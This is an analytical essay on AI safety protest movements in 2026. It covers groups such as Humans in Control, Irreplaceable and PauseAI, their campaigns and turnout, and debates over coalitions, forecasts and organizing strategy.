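Other climate groups also used their usual methods in their AI campaigns. That September, 26 organizations, among them Greenpeace USA, Sunrise's New York hub and several 350 chapters, sponsored a week of protests in New York. The schedule for the *Unplug AI Week of Action* included a two-hour course in birddogging, the practice of confronting politicians on film, which had worked well for Sunrise in 2018. Some of the sponsors were still using the technique, so they didn't have to learn it from a book. But the protests were about data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, and the organizers said they wanted to show that the technology companies were a "climate villain".

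### Humans in Control

Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026 because hardly anyone in AI safety was doing grassroots work. By summer the main job was building and managing an organization over several years, and on August 10 Gates handed leadership to Warnow, who had more experience with that work. Warnow had also worked on congressional and presidential campaigns, and had found the group after becoming worried about advanced AI.

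Humans in Control organizes its volunteer teams on the snowflake model and looks for people who can volunteer regularly, especially students, parents and residents of small towns. It concentrates on the states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, where candidates spend months meeting voters at small gatherings. Volunteers can ask candidates in person what they would do about AI, often before the candidates have settled on an answer. The group thinks this works best when several candidates are competing for the same voters.

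American tax law shapes how Humans in Control funds its work. Its charitable arm can train volunteers and educate the public but can't legally fund work aimed at candidates, so the group has a second arm for that. Gifts to the second arm aren't tax-deductible. The group accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies but not from their founders or top executives.

Its near-term goal is for the winner of the 2028 election to take meaningful executive action on AI in early 2029. Candidates' promises don't guarantee this. Nearly all the Democratic candidates backed the Green New Deal resolution, but Congress never adopted it. Executive action needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can cancel it, as Donald Trump canceled Joe Biden's order on AI.

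Early 2029 may also seem late to the people who are most afraid of AI. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiled Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who had put her astrophysics studies on hold because she believed AI could cause human extinction within two years. If she is right, that could happen before the next president takes office. Humans in Control also supports efforts to win safeguards from the current administration, but it has built its program around the election.

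The group announced its plan on LessWrong, where many readers were likely to look for flaws, and listed reasons the plan might fail.

| Why it might fail | The group's response |
|---|---|
| In-person organizing grows too slowly to matter in 2028 | Add remote programs and put early-voting states first |
| People care about present harms but won't organize around loss of control | Connect the two in talks and training |
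| It doesn't earn trust across party lines | Stress common-sense rules, accountability and families, and recruit a more politically diverse team |
| Volunteers push for policies that don't reduce the main risks | Use training, community agreements and clear core messages |
| Politics or technology takes an unexpected turn | Build teams that can switch to a new target |
| Grassroots pressure isn't enough | Leave policy, technical work and diplomacy to others |

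The first response may produce fewer leaders, because remote programs grow faster partly by asking less of people. The second and fourth problems are the same problem at two stages. A parent who joins because a chatbot harmed a child has good reason to spend every free evening on a child safety bill, and one talk about superintelligence may not change that. On its donation page, Humans in Control puts children and families first and promises to protect "people today" before "humanity tomorrow". Its trainers then have to move volunteers from the first goal to the second.

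The group planned a national day of action called "AI Reality Check" for Saturday, November 14, when volunteers in many towns would give the same presentation about AI risks. It resembled 350.org's day of action in 2009, but giving a presentation is harder than sending in a photograph because the volunteer has to find an audience, explain a difficult argument and answer questions about it. The group could therefore also use the day to see who might lead a team. Counting the towns would show how far the presentation had spread, but the group would learn more by checking which presenters had recruited a helper and were still active in the new year.

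### Irreplaceable

Irreplaceable launched in August 2026. According to KQED, its founders were several climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions. Aroneanu had worked at the American Civil Liberties Union and Climate United after leaving 350.org. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that Jeremy Ornstein, an Irreplaceable organizer, was a key organizer at Sunrise from 2018 to 2022. He had also been active in Humans First, a group that brings together progressives and Trump supporters who distrust the AI companies.

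Irreplaceable's home page discusses jobs, children's safety and electricity bills before presenting the group's three demands, for "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". The page never uses the word "superintelligence", but the careers page names preventing superintelligence as part of the group's mission, so job applicants get a more exact account of its aim than people who sign up for text messages.

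Irreplaceable has published a plan with a task for each year. In 2026 it wants to turn anger over data centers, layoffs and bills into a base of supporters, eventually millions of them. In 2027 it wants to bring unions, parents, teachers, nurses, religious leaders and climate groups together to write a shared federal agenda. In 2028 it will press every politician to endorse all three demands in return for the movement's support. In 2029 it will push the new president and Congress to act within a hundred days. Members of Congress who side with the companies would face hundreds of angry people at their public meetings. The group wants binding rules in force by January 1, 2030.

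That leaves less than a year between the inauguration and the deadline. Irreplaceable has allowed itself a little over three years from launch to law. Congress passed its major climate law in 2022, about five years after Sunrise launched, and by then Sunrise had lost many of its members.

Irreplaceable's plan also departs from the front-loading that Momentum's trainers taught Sunrise's founders. The group is recruiting first and will set its detailed agenda with its partners in the second year. This gives a nurses' union or a church a reason to take part, since it can still help decide the agenda. But people who join in 2026 can't know exactly what they are joining. Sunrise's founders left the Green New Deal vague for similar reasons and later could not agree on what compromises to accept.

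Irreplaceable doesn't explain in its plan how a newcomer would become a leader. It seems to expect its partners to supply many of the people, much as Black churches did in Nashville. That could be far faster than building teams from nothing, but members of a partner union answer to that union and may stop coming when it turns to another issue.

### The October 20 walkout

Irreplaceable's first national protest grew out of the alarm of September 2026. Its walkout page quoted Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, along with the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, an OpenAI researcher and two US senators. All the quotations dated from September 3 to 14. They were a good way to present a technical argument to people who had never studied the subject, because a reader who can't judge whether AI might escape control can still see that people who build it are worried.

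In the Englers' terms, Coxon's resignation was a trigger event, and the walkout was a chance to absorb the people the resignation had stirred up. But the walkout came six weeks later, whereas Sunrise began absorbing newcomers within days of the Pelosi sit-in. Irreplaceable was only a month old when Coxon resigned, so it had no trained core ready to do the same.

The walkout was a distributed action, with rallies in many places on one day. Irreplaceable confirmed the sites itself and directed people to them, whereas 350.org's volunteers in 2009 chose their own events and put them on a public map. Central control makes it easier to keep the message consistent and avoid an embarrassing protest, but a person in a town without a site has to travel or stay home unless someone at headquarters helps them set one up.

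Most of the 18 partners listed on the page, such as National Nurses United, Women's March, Public Citizen and Sunrise, were older organizations with other main concerns. Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race joined them. KQED reported rallies in 50 American cities and college campuses, including Los Angeles and New York. About two dozen people turned up outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, where Ornstein and an organizer from Stop the AI Race spoke. The crowd's signs included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

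If all 50 sites had drawn two dozen people, as San Francisco did, about 1,200 would have taken part across the country, so 50 sites need not mean a large crowd. This isn't an estimate of turnout, because a big campus could easily have drawn several times as many people as San Francisco, and a small town only a handful. Two dozen is a poor result for a city where so many people work on AI or worry about it. A month later, more than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters there.

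A walkout is also harder to join than a weekend march, because people have to leave work or class. That can be an advantage if enough people take part, because an employer or university notices empty desks. Two dozen protesters outside an office don't have that effect unless the people inside walk out too.

The walkout gave Irreplaceable a list of people willing to spend part of a Tuesday protesting. Judging it as Sunrise's founders would requires knowing how many sites became local groups that kept meeting.

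### The nuclear freeze as a model

Like Irreplaceable, the journalist Garrison Lovely looked to the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, and he argued for copying it in The Nation on September 25, 2026. Two days earlier, he and Aroneanu were due to discuss AI at a New York bar, according to Hill Heat. So the comparison was circulating among people who knew one another, though it's unclear who thought of it first.

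The original idea came from Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student. Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in 1980, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. As Lovely tells it, Forsberg had thought hard about why earlier campaigns had failed to catch on. They opposed one weapon at a time, which meant arguing over technical details, and they asked the United States to act alone. She expected a simple freeze on both sides to win "overwhelming popular support".

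Randy Kehler, who had resisted the Vietnam draft, and other local activists put the proposal on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts that year. It won 59% of the vote in places that also voted for Ronald Reagan. Similar measures then passed almost everywhere they appeared, in votes that covered about a third of the American electorate. Catholic bishops, unions, retired admirals and Hollywood celebrities joined the campaign. The Reagan administration also increased support for it by frightening people. One defense official said the country could recover from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years, and that everyone would survive if there were "enough shovels to go around".

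Irreplaceable tells its supporters that after the Central Park rally of June 1982, "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". Admirers of the antinuclear movement can point out that Reagan had begun to say publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war, and that talks on cutting long-range missiles opened that June. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles.

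But skeptics can fairly reply that the two governments never agreed to a freeze. The House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate voted one down. The missile talks collapsed at the end of that year, and in 1984 Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who supported the freeze. The world's stockpile of warheads kept growing until 1986. Reagan's supporters credit his military build-up for the 1987 treaty, and others give most of the credit to Gorbachev. The movement probably made arms control more attractive to a president facing reelection, a real achievement but a smaller one than Irreplaceable claims.

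The comparison with AI is strongest on Forsberg's main point, because "Freeze AI" is simple and people can support it without knowing how a model works. It is weaker on the other half of her design. Forsberg believed that voters disliked one-sided measures, but Irreplaceable aims for federal legislation, which would leave companies in China free to continue. Humans in Control's proposal for a verifiable international agreement is closer to hers.

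People in 1982 had also seen photographs of Hiroshima, so campaigners didn't have to prove that the weapons worked. The two governments owned the missiles, while private companies build frontier AI and expect to make a lot of money from it.

AI groups could still learn from the order of events. The million people in Central Park came after almost two years of local votes, in which volunteers persuaded their neighbors one town at a time. Irreplaceable held its walkout about two months after its launch. Campaigning for a city council vote or a county ballot measure might be a better next step than another national day of protest, because a local campaign has a date, a result and work for volunteers until then.

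### The London marches

In Britain, Extinction Rebellion organized a protest against AI, the "March Against the Machines," with Pull the Plug on December 5, 2026. Pull the Plug is a campaign group started by people worried about AI's effects on their work, communities and environment. The marchers carried giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street.

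Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists complaints about misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage, but doesn't mention extinction. It invites people to march in blocs for climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student groups. Pull The Plug's *About Us* says the group isn't against AI. The group wants citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people advised by experts, to make binding decisions about the technology, and it promises to set one up itself if the government won't. Extinction Rebellion has demanded a citizens' assembly on climate since 2018.

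PauseAI marched with Pull the Plug in February but held its own rally on November 21, where it called for a halt to the most advanced systems.

| March | Organizers | What they wanted | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others | A slowdown, for many different reasons | About 200 (Real Media) to 300 (da Rui and Fournes) |
| November 21 | PauseAI | A halt to advanced AI until it is safe | "Hundreds" (Anadolu Ajansı) to 1,000 (Mills) |
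| December 5 | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion | Public control of AI | "Hundreds" (Royle and Mills) |

The low figure for February comes from Real Media's *Pull the Plug*. For December, Royle (2026) also counted hundreds in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*. That report appeared in Socialist Worker, which supported the march and had no reason to understate its size.

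These numbers suggest that a broad cause doesn't always draw a bigger crowd. PauseAI's rally, which made a single demand, was probably at least as large as the march two weeks later, which covered a wide range of grievances. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, so the gap may be small or nonexistent. PauseAI also had tens of thousands of new names to invite after September. Still, the range of grievances in December didn't produce a mass march.

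It did bring people whom PauseAI would struggle to reach. A group of 35 came by coach from north Devon, where the company XLinks wants to build a huge data center near the town of Great Torrington. One of them told Socialist Worker that hundreds of people had joined public meetings about it and that the whole town was opposed. Campaigners from Brick Lane in east London came to protest against another data center, which they said would take land in an area short of housing. Like the Black mothers at Lawson's first workshops, these people already knew they had a problem.

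### The argument over broad coalitions

AI safety groups have to decide how far to join forces with people like the Devon marchers. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI argued for this at the February march, in a speech quoted in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. "We do not agree on everything," he told the crowd, but he said that people worried about safety, labor, art and democracy had all concluded that AI should slow down.

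The best argument for his position is the size of existing groups' memberships. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a proposed march on Washington about extinction risk. Unions, churches and parents' groups already have members, meeting rooms and contacts in both parties, and no AI safety group could build a comparable membership by 2028. In March 2026 the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. PauseAI and ControlAI also endorsed it.

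Supporters of a broad coalition also think extinction is a poor way to start a conversation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another forum post, cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower progress. To explain why so much concern has produced so little law, the post suggests that campaigners have talked too much about catastrophe. Levine and Kline's experiments, in which frightening emails made people less likely to sign a petition, are consistent with this. But the poll measured support for rules, which is much easier to give than support for a halt, and it doesn't show how many of the 80% would attend a meeting.

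Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that safety advocates may have to give up some control of the message. It argues that a sense of unfairness and demoralization is already moving people to act, and that advocates can either join that movement and influence it or stay outside and have no say in its demands.

Those who want to keep extinction at the center can point to September 2026, when PauseAI UK's sign-ups surged after Coxon's warning and news stories about AI agents hacking companies. "Suddenly the message clicks", the group's director, Joseph Miller, told Foot. No campaign about jobs or data centers had given PauseAI a similar surge. A credible insider's warning that AI could kill everyone may move more people than a careful message about electricity bills, even if the same warning from a stranger with a leaflet does not.

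They can also argue that a coalition's allies might win their demands without reducing the danger from AI. XLinks says its Devon data center would recycle its cooling water, though a local councillor doubts it. If the company proved her wrong, paid for its own electricity and moved to a site that nobody minded, it would meet most of the neighbors' objections, but the data center could still be used to train a more dangerous model. Similarly, a citizens' assembly like the one Pull the Plug wants could listen to the experts and vote for faster development.

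The organizers of New York's week of action and PauseAI both use the word "pause", but they mean different things by it. The organizers wrote that people could "pause this technology" while working out how to use it for good. PauseAI means that companies should stop building more capable systems until somebody can show that they are safe. A government could grant the first kind of pause, but not the second, by keeping AI out of schools for a year.

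Allies also bring their own politics. Spitfire News criticized Humans First for praising Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican sponsor of an online child safety bill, who had implied that the bill's real purpose was to limit what children could read about being transgender. Meanwhile, the New York organizers attacked an OpenAI executive for donating to Trump's political committee, and the walkout's partners included Women's March and a group called Schools Drop ICE. A conservative who fears superintelligence might not feel welcome among them. Humans in Control says people in both parties have liked its message, but it also took part in the walkout, and it will need Republicans in the early primary states. The nuclear freeze won in places that voted for Reagan partly because its supporters sought out people who disagreed with them about nearly everything else.

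Some groups outside AI safety do take the larger danger seriously. When company leaders called for a pause in September, the digital rights group Fight for the Future responded with *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). That position could hold a coalition together, because people can resent the billionaires and still believe their engineers' warnings.

A broad coalition makes the most sense when an ally's demand would slow frontier AI. A national moratorium on large data centers would do that, whatever its supporters' reasons, because companies need enormous numbers of computers to train their best models. Companies could still build abroad, though, and a ban in a single county would only move construction elsewhere. Child safety rules and payments to laid-off workers might be good laws, but they wouldn't slow frontier AI.

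Irreplaceable supports only politicians who endorse all three of its demands, and this rule is its one safeguard against losing the extinction claim. The rule should work well enough during the 2028 campaign, when candidates risk little by endorsing the demands. It would be harder to keep in 2029 if Congress offered strong protection for jobs and nothing on superintelligence, because National Nurses United would then have to help defeat a law that protected nurses.

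## The dispute over whether these methods suit a small, technical cause, 2025–2026

Irreplaceable wants binding federal rules on AI by January 1, 2030, and Humans in Control wants the next president to act in early 2029. Both groups took their dates from the American election calendar. Some forecasters expect the AI systems these groups fear to arrive before those dates.

### Campaign calendars and AI forecasts

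The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

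An estimate from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, did most to change their minds. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of AI helping that much was below 4%. Lifland and colleagues don't yet know why the model put the chance so low. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and it would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were only 1.3 times. Most of the group's simpler calculations also give dates between the summer of 2027 and the middle of 2028, but some of them start from the same recent trend.

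Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed him and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters. The two disagreed about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research with a fixed supply of computers. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect that, and his middle estimate for full automation is 2040.

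| Year | What the campaigners plan | What the forecasters expect |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Irreplaceable and its partners write a federal agenda | Lifland and colleagues: AI that can replace the best human AI researchers |
| 2028 | Volunteers question candidates, and voters choose a president | AI better than any human expert before 2029: over 50% (Kokotajlo), about 20% (Erdil) |
| 2029 | The new president acts, and Congress passes a law | |
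| 2030 | Binding rules are in force from January 1 | |
| 2040 | | Erdil's middle estimate for full automation |

A campaign that succeeds in early 2029 has about a four-in-five chance of being in time by Erdil's figure, and less than an even chance by Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows AI down, which is what the campaigners hope to do. But they don't expect to win anything binding before 2029, so they can't count on their own success to give them more time.

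Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which he told Transformer changed the public's mind very quickly. Parliament took much longer. Campaigners formed their committee in 1787, Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and slavery itself lasted about three more decades. The Nashville students won their first lunch counters within a year of starting their Tuesday workshops, because they needed only six stores to agree. An AI treaty would need at least two rival governments to agree, so the slavery campaign is probably the better guide.

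Erdil also thinks it is too early to pause. One reason, according to the podcast's subtitle, is that people "still won't understand what's at stake" if a pause comes now. This is an objection to the groups' demand, not to their methods, since someone who shares his view could still want volunteers to spend the next few years giving talks in libraries.

### Mobilizing at once or organizing first

Remmelt Ellen, an activist who has worked with Stop AI, argued in spring 2025 that there might be no time to organize. Ellen accepted that building a large movement is slow, because it has to listen to many communities, agree on a campaign and train organizers. But American tariffs might start a recession, customers might cancel their AI subscriptions, and investors might tire of covering AI companies' losses. The companies would then be weak for a while, and groups that could mobilize supporters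 quickly could push for restrictions. Ellen wanted donors to fund more full-time staff at groups already resisting AI, including those of voice actors, tech workers and Christians, as well as PauseAI and Stop AI.

This argument for haste is unusual because it depends on the AI companies failing. No such crash had come by November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. A donor who followed Ellen's advice would still have helped groups that needed money that September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off a different kind of surge. Ellen also wanted to fund coaches for these groups, so the plan included some organizing.

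Da Rui and Fournes, of PauseAI, draw the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. They argue that trainers and local groups must be in place before a trigger event. PauseAI UK had trouble absorbing the people who signed up in September, which supports their argument.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a group could prepare in two years. The group starts with 200 organizers. In each half-year, every organizer trains some new ones, and then some of those who started the half-year as organizers leave. The next total is the current total multiplied by the sum of the share who stay and the number each organizer trains. In the first row, the multiplier is 0.7 + 0.5, or 1.2.

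| Each half-year | Start | 6 months | 1 year | 18 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% stay, each trains 0.5 | 200 | 240 | 288 | 346 | 415 |
| 50% stay, each trains 0.5 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 70% stay, each trains 1 | 200 | 340 | 578 | 983 | 1,670 |

Suppose a trigger event brings in 20,000 people. At the low end of Paul Engler's estimate, each organizer can manage a dozen newcomers. At that rate, 200 organizers could look after 2,400 people, 415 could look after about 5,000, and 1,670 could look after all 20,000. A group that trains organizers quickly for two years could therefore keep people whom an unprepared group would lose.

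The timing is less favorable, since a group that started in December 2026 would reach its two-year total just after the 2028 election. At the end of 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect AI to have overtaken the best AI researchers, it would have 288 organizers in the first case and 578 in the third. Real groups also rarely keep up a steady rate, because early recruits tend to be the keenest and the easiest to find.

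Ellen has a point about the next year, when a group can do little more than mobilize the people it already has. If AI takes longer, the organizers trained in that year will matter more than its protests. A group that doesn't know which forecast to believe should probably spend most of its effort on training, and use its protests to find people worth training.

### Who has to understand the argument

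Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that a popular movement can handle the subject. He told Transformer that there is a huge gap in knowledge between the few insiders and everyone else, and that people are "just not that good" at bridging it. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, expects that passionate people with a poor understanding of AI would overwhelm a broad alliance. His example was the arguments over data centers' water use.

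Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, replied that many technical people underestimate the public. Akshyae Singh, a co-founder of the accelerator behind the Frame Fellowship for online creators, made a similar point about explaining the danger to family members. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes a fellowship event in Berkeley where people who usually made videos about romance novels or tech tips got advice on how to talk about rogue AI.

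A campaign can do much of its work without settling this. People who brief legislators or answer skeptical journalists need to know how a model could escape control, what a treaty would forbid and how inspectors would check compliance. Marching, booking a hall, welcoming newcomers and writing a short letter take only commitment. Da Rui and Fournes divide PauseAI's work along these lines.

PauseAI Australia learned to support new volunteers after a bad start. One of its founders, commenting on the post by da Rui and Fournes, described spending about six hours on a first email to a politician. At the meeting that followed, a staff member said that frontier AI was not the politician's department and that no constituent had ever raised it. The volunteer left "confused and demoralised". New volunteers now get sample emails, and an experienced member can go to the first meeting with them or in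 their place. A volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting after sending a single letter and asked a more experienced colleague to attend.

The volunteer who wrote that letter needed very little expertise, and the chapter needed only one person who could handle the meeting. This helps a small group, as long as it has enough experts to follow up. If a thousand letters produced a hundred meetings in a month, the Australian chapter would run short of people who could handle them.

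Recruiting is harder to divide up, because the person who explains the cause to a friend is usually a volunteer. If each retelling preserved 80% of the argument, about 41% would remain after four retellings. The missing parts matter because the steps of the argument depend on one another. For example, a listener who hears only that engineers can't fully predict their systems is left with a complaint about careless companies.

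People usually hear about a cause from more than one friend, however. If three friends each pass on a random 41% of the argument, a listener has about a 79% chance of hearing any given part from at least one of them. In practice, all three will probably leave out the same difficult part. A shared training is more reliable because everyone who attends is one retelling away from the original. Momentum's trainers taught newcomers a movement's whole story for this reason, which applies more strongly to AI than to most causes.

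### A danger with no local site

Civil rights and climate campaigners could organize around particular places, such as segregated lunch counters in Nashville or land in the path of a pipeline. Human extinction hasn't happened and would affect everyone at once, so no town has more reason than another to organize against it, and people everywhere can leave the work to somebody else. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a June 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence by a writer from Social Change Lab, similarly argued that AI's risks felt too abstract or distant, and that people found it hard to connect with them without human stories.

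Other harms from AI have identifiable victims. Detroit police, for example, wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Waging Nonviolence credits his case with forcing cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. San Francisco passed its ban in 2019, before his arrest, but his case did give later campaigners a specific person to talk about.

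Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that left-wing organizers put the people most affected at the center of a campaign because they will fight the hardest. With data centers, organizers know who those people are. During the Unplug AI Week of Action, climate groups planned protests at the New York offices of OpenAI, Amazon and Google and at a gas plant in Gowanus, Brooklyn. They could tell residents that data centers were raising their bills and keeping an old gas plant open. An AI safety group can protest at the same OpenAI office, but it can't point to anyone hurt by systems the company hasn't built yet.

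Da Rui and Fournes think this will change. They say the public may currently see AI safety as an "ally movement", in which people act for others, in this case future generations. They expect it to grow faster once people see that their own lives are at risk, because movements in which people defend their own interests have generally done better. Anyone who believed the forecasts for 2027 would see the danger as personal. But an AI volunteer's motive depends on the technical argument, so losing the argument in retelling also removes the motive.

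Few people had made this connection by 2025. Transformer cites a poll that year by the research group Seismic, in which extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Irreplaceable leads with everyday grievances, which gives people a reason to come to a meeting, but perhaps not to fight for a slowdown.

### What the events of 2026 changed

The Waging Nonviolence article also said that the movement lacked a leading voice and a trigger event, which would probably be something awful, such as a disaster with an autonomous weapon or sudden mass unemployment. Coxon's resignation in September 2026 was a trigger event that hurt nobody, so a warning can be enough if the right person gives it. Its effect may not last, though, because a warning would be easier to forget than photographs of a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton also warned of human extinction in 2023, and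 news coverage soon turned to other subjects.

The movement still had no leading spokesperson at the end of 2026. Its most persuasive speakers were AI researchers and executives, but none of them ran a protest group. Ella Baker might have thought this an advantage, since she worried about movements that depended on one famous person. But reporters had no obvious person to call, and several groups with different demands competed to speak for the movement.

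In April 2026 Transformer argued that the movement lacked ordinary people. It described a protest outside Anthropic the month before that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a joke about computer chips that few passersby would have understood. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US once attributed small crowds to the fact that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

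By October that description no longer fit every protest. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that local students planned to join Irreplaceable's national walkout. At SUNY Purchase, a public college north of New York City, the walkout drew dozens of students from different majors, according to News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026). A fuller version of Irreplaceable's walkout page lists 22 partners and has a link for anyone who wants to host a walkout.

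Transformer's criticism no longer holds for crowds, since the walkout showed that people outside the AI safety world will come to a protest about AI. It may still hold for the groups' own volunteers, because the groups have yet to show that such protesters will become members.

### Persuading officials or winning voters

Leicht's second objection is that a badly run popular movement could ruin what he considers AI safety's two great assets, the credibility of its experts and most people's vague support for regulation. This objection applies whether or not the public can follow the argument. An expert who shares a stage with someone making wild claims loses some credibility, and vague support can vanish once people connect a cause with the political party they oppose.

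Felix De Simone organizes volunteers for PauseAI US, but he too fears polarization. He told Transformer that climate change had become a partisan issue in the United States and that AI safety must avoid this "at all costs". The risk is especially serious for a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. If either party comes to see a pause as the other's cause, a president who wants a treaty may not get it approved.

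Americans might have divided over climate change without any protests, because oil companies paid for campaigns against climate laws and party leaders took sides. Climate politics therefore doesn't show that protest caused the partisan split. AI could also become partisan without protests, since Senator Bernie Sanders and other politicians have already taken up the issue. Nobody has measured whether AI protests have pushed away voters in either party.

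PauseAI's remedy is to look for language that people across the political spectrum can accept. Ellen instead wanted donors to support many groups with conflicting ideologies, so that the issue wouldn't become identified with the left or the right. Ellen's idea may suit the subject better, because a conservative church can reach people who would ignore an email from Women's March. But it would also mean less control over what each group says. Most of the walkout's partners lean left, so American groups haven't yet put either remedy into practice.

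Another doubt is whether public pressure adds much when a few officials and executives make the decisions. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, suggested to da Rui and Fournes that people in the field with White House contacts had much more leverage than a movement. The commenter also thought surveys could already show legislators that the public was worried. Da Rui and Fournes concede that governments agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it.

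They answer that AI companies and governments have far more to gain from continuing than anyone had from human cloning. Few companies expected large profits from cloning people, and the United Nations' 2005 declaration against it isn't binding. Fournes agrees that changing the mind of someone at the top achieves more than changing a voter's. But the industry has already spent heavily on influencing people at the top, while few groups have tried to organize voters, so he expects a small organization to achieve more by working with voters.

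Fournes, who used to work in finance, also explains why persuaded officials do nothing by comparing them to fund managers. A manager who loses money usually keeps his clients only if everybody else lost money too. Similarly, speaking up about AI is riskier for a politician before thousands of voters have done so. This fits Saskia Bricmont's request to PauseAI for more public support.

At least one politician responded to persuasion without mass public pressure. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, suggested after PauseAI's Brussels conference that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could include conditional limits on developing systems beyond certain levels of capability. Only eight members of the Parliament attended the conference. Turning his suggestion into a rule that survives industry lobbying would be harder, and voters' support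 would probably matter more for that.

Insiders also have some reason to keep their distance from protesters. Fournes wrote that people like Yoshua Bengio avoid associating with PauseAI's advocacy to protect a middle-ground position. This distance makes PauseAI look less respectable than it otherwise might, but it lets Bengio talk to officials who would not meet a protester and limits the damage to him if a protest goes badly.

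McCoy replies to the insiders that Congress will legislate on AI sooner or later and that organized groups will shape the result. AI would be a public issue even if safety groups didn't appeal to voters, because the industry and its other critics already do. Voters can help most by making a policy last longer than Biden's executive order on AI did.

These organizing methods are less useful for winning a political fight in 2027. Americans don't elect another president or Congress until November 2028, and if Lifland and colleagues are right, a few executives and the current administration will make the most important decisions before then. Organizers would have to find other kinds of pressure. Transformer points out that customers, workers and investors also have power over a company, and Anthropic's employees and new shareholders are easier to reach than the president.

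### How well each method fits

These ratings are for the AI safety groups as they stood in early December 2026.

| Method | What it needs | Do AI groups have it? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent action training | Months of practice in person, a target people can confront, and support from outside the group | Partly. They have office doors to block, but few people and little known rehearsal | Moderate for discipline under attack, from the Nashville interviews. Weak for changing policy |
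| Ladder of engagement | Organizers with time for one-to-one meetings, and useful work at every step | Partly. There is plenty of work, but too few organizers | Strong for small first steps, from Hahrie Han's experiments. Weak for producing leaders |
| Distributed chapters | Local leaders, a message that survives retelling, and some central support | Partly. PauseAI has more than fifteen national groups, but its message drifts and its money is uncertain | Moderate for spreading activity quickly. Weak for lasting membership |
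| Momentum-driven mobilization | A trigger event, a story and strategy ready beforehand, and a trained core | Mostly not. The trigger came in September 2026, before the groups had enough trainers | Weak, from case studies of movements that had already grown |
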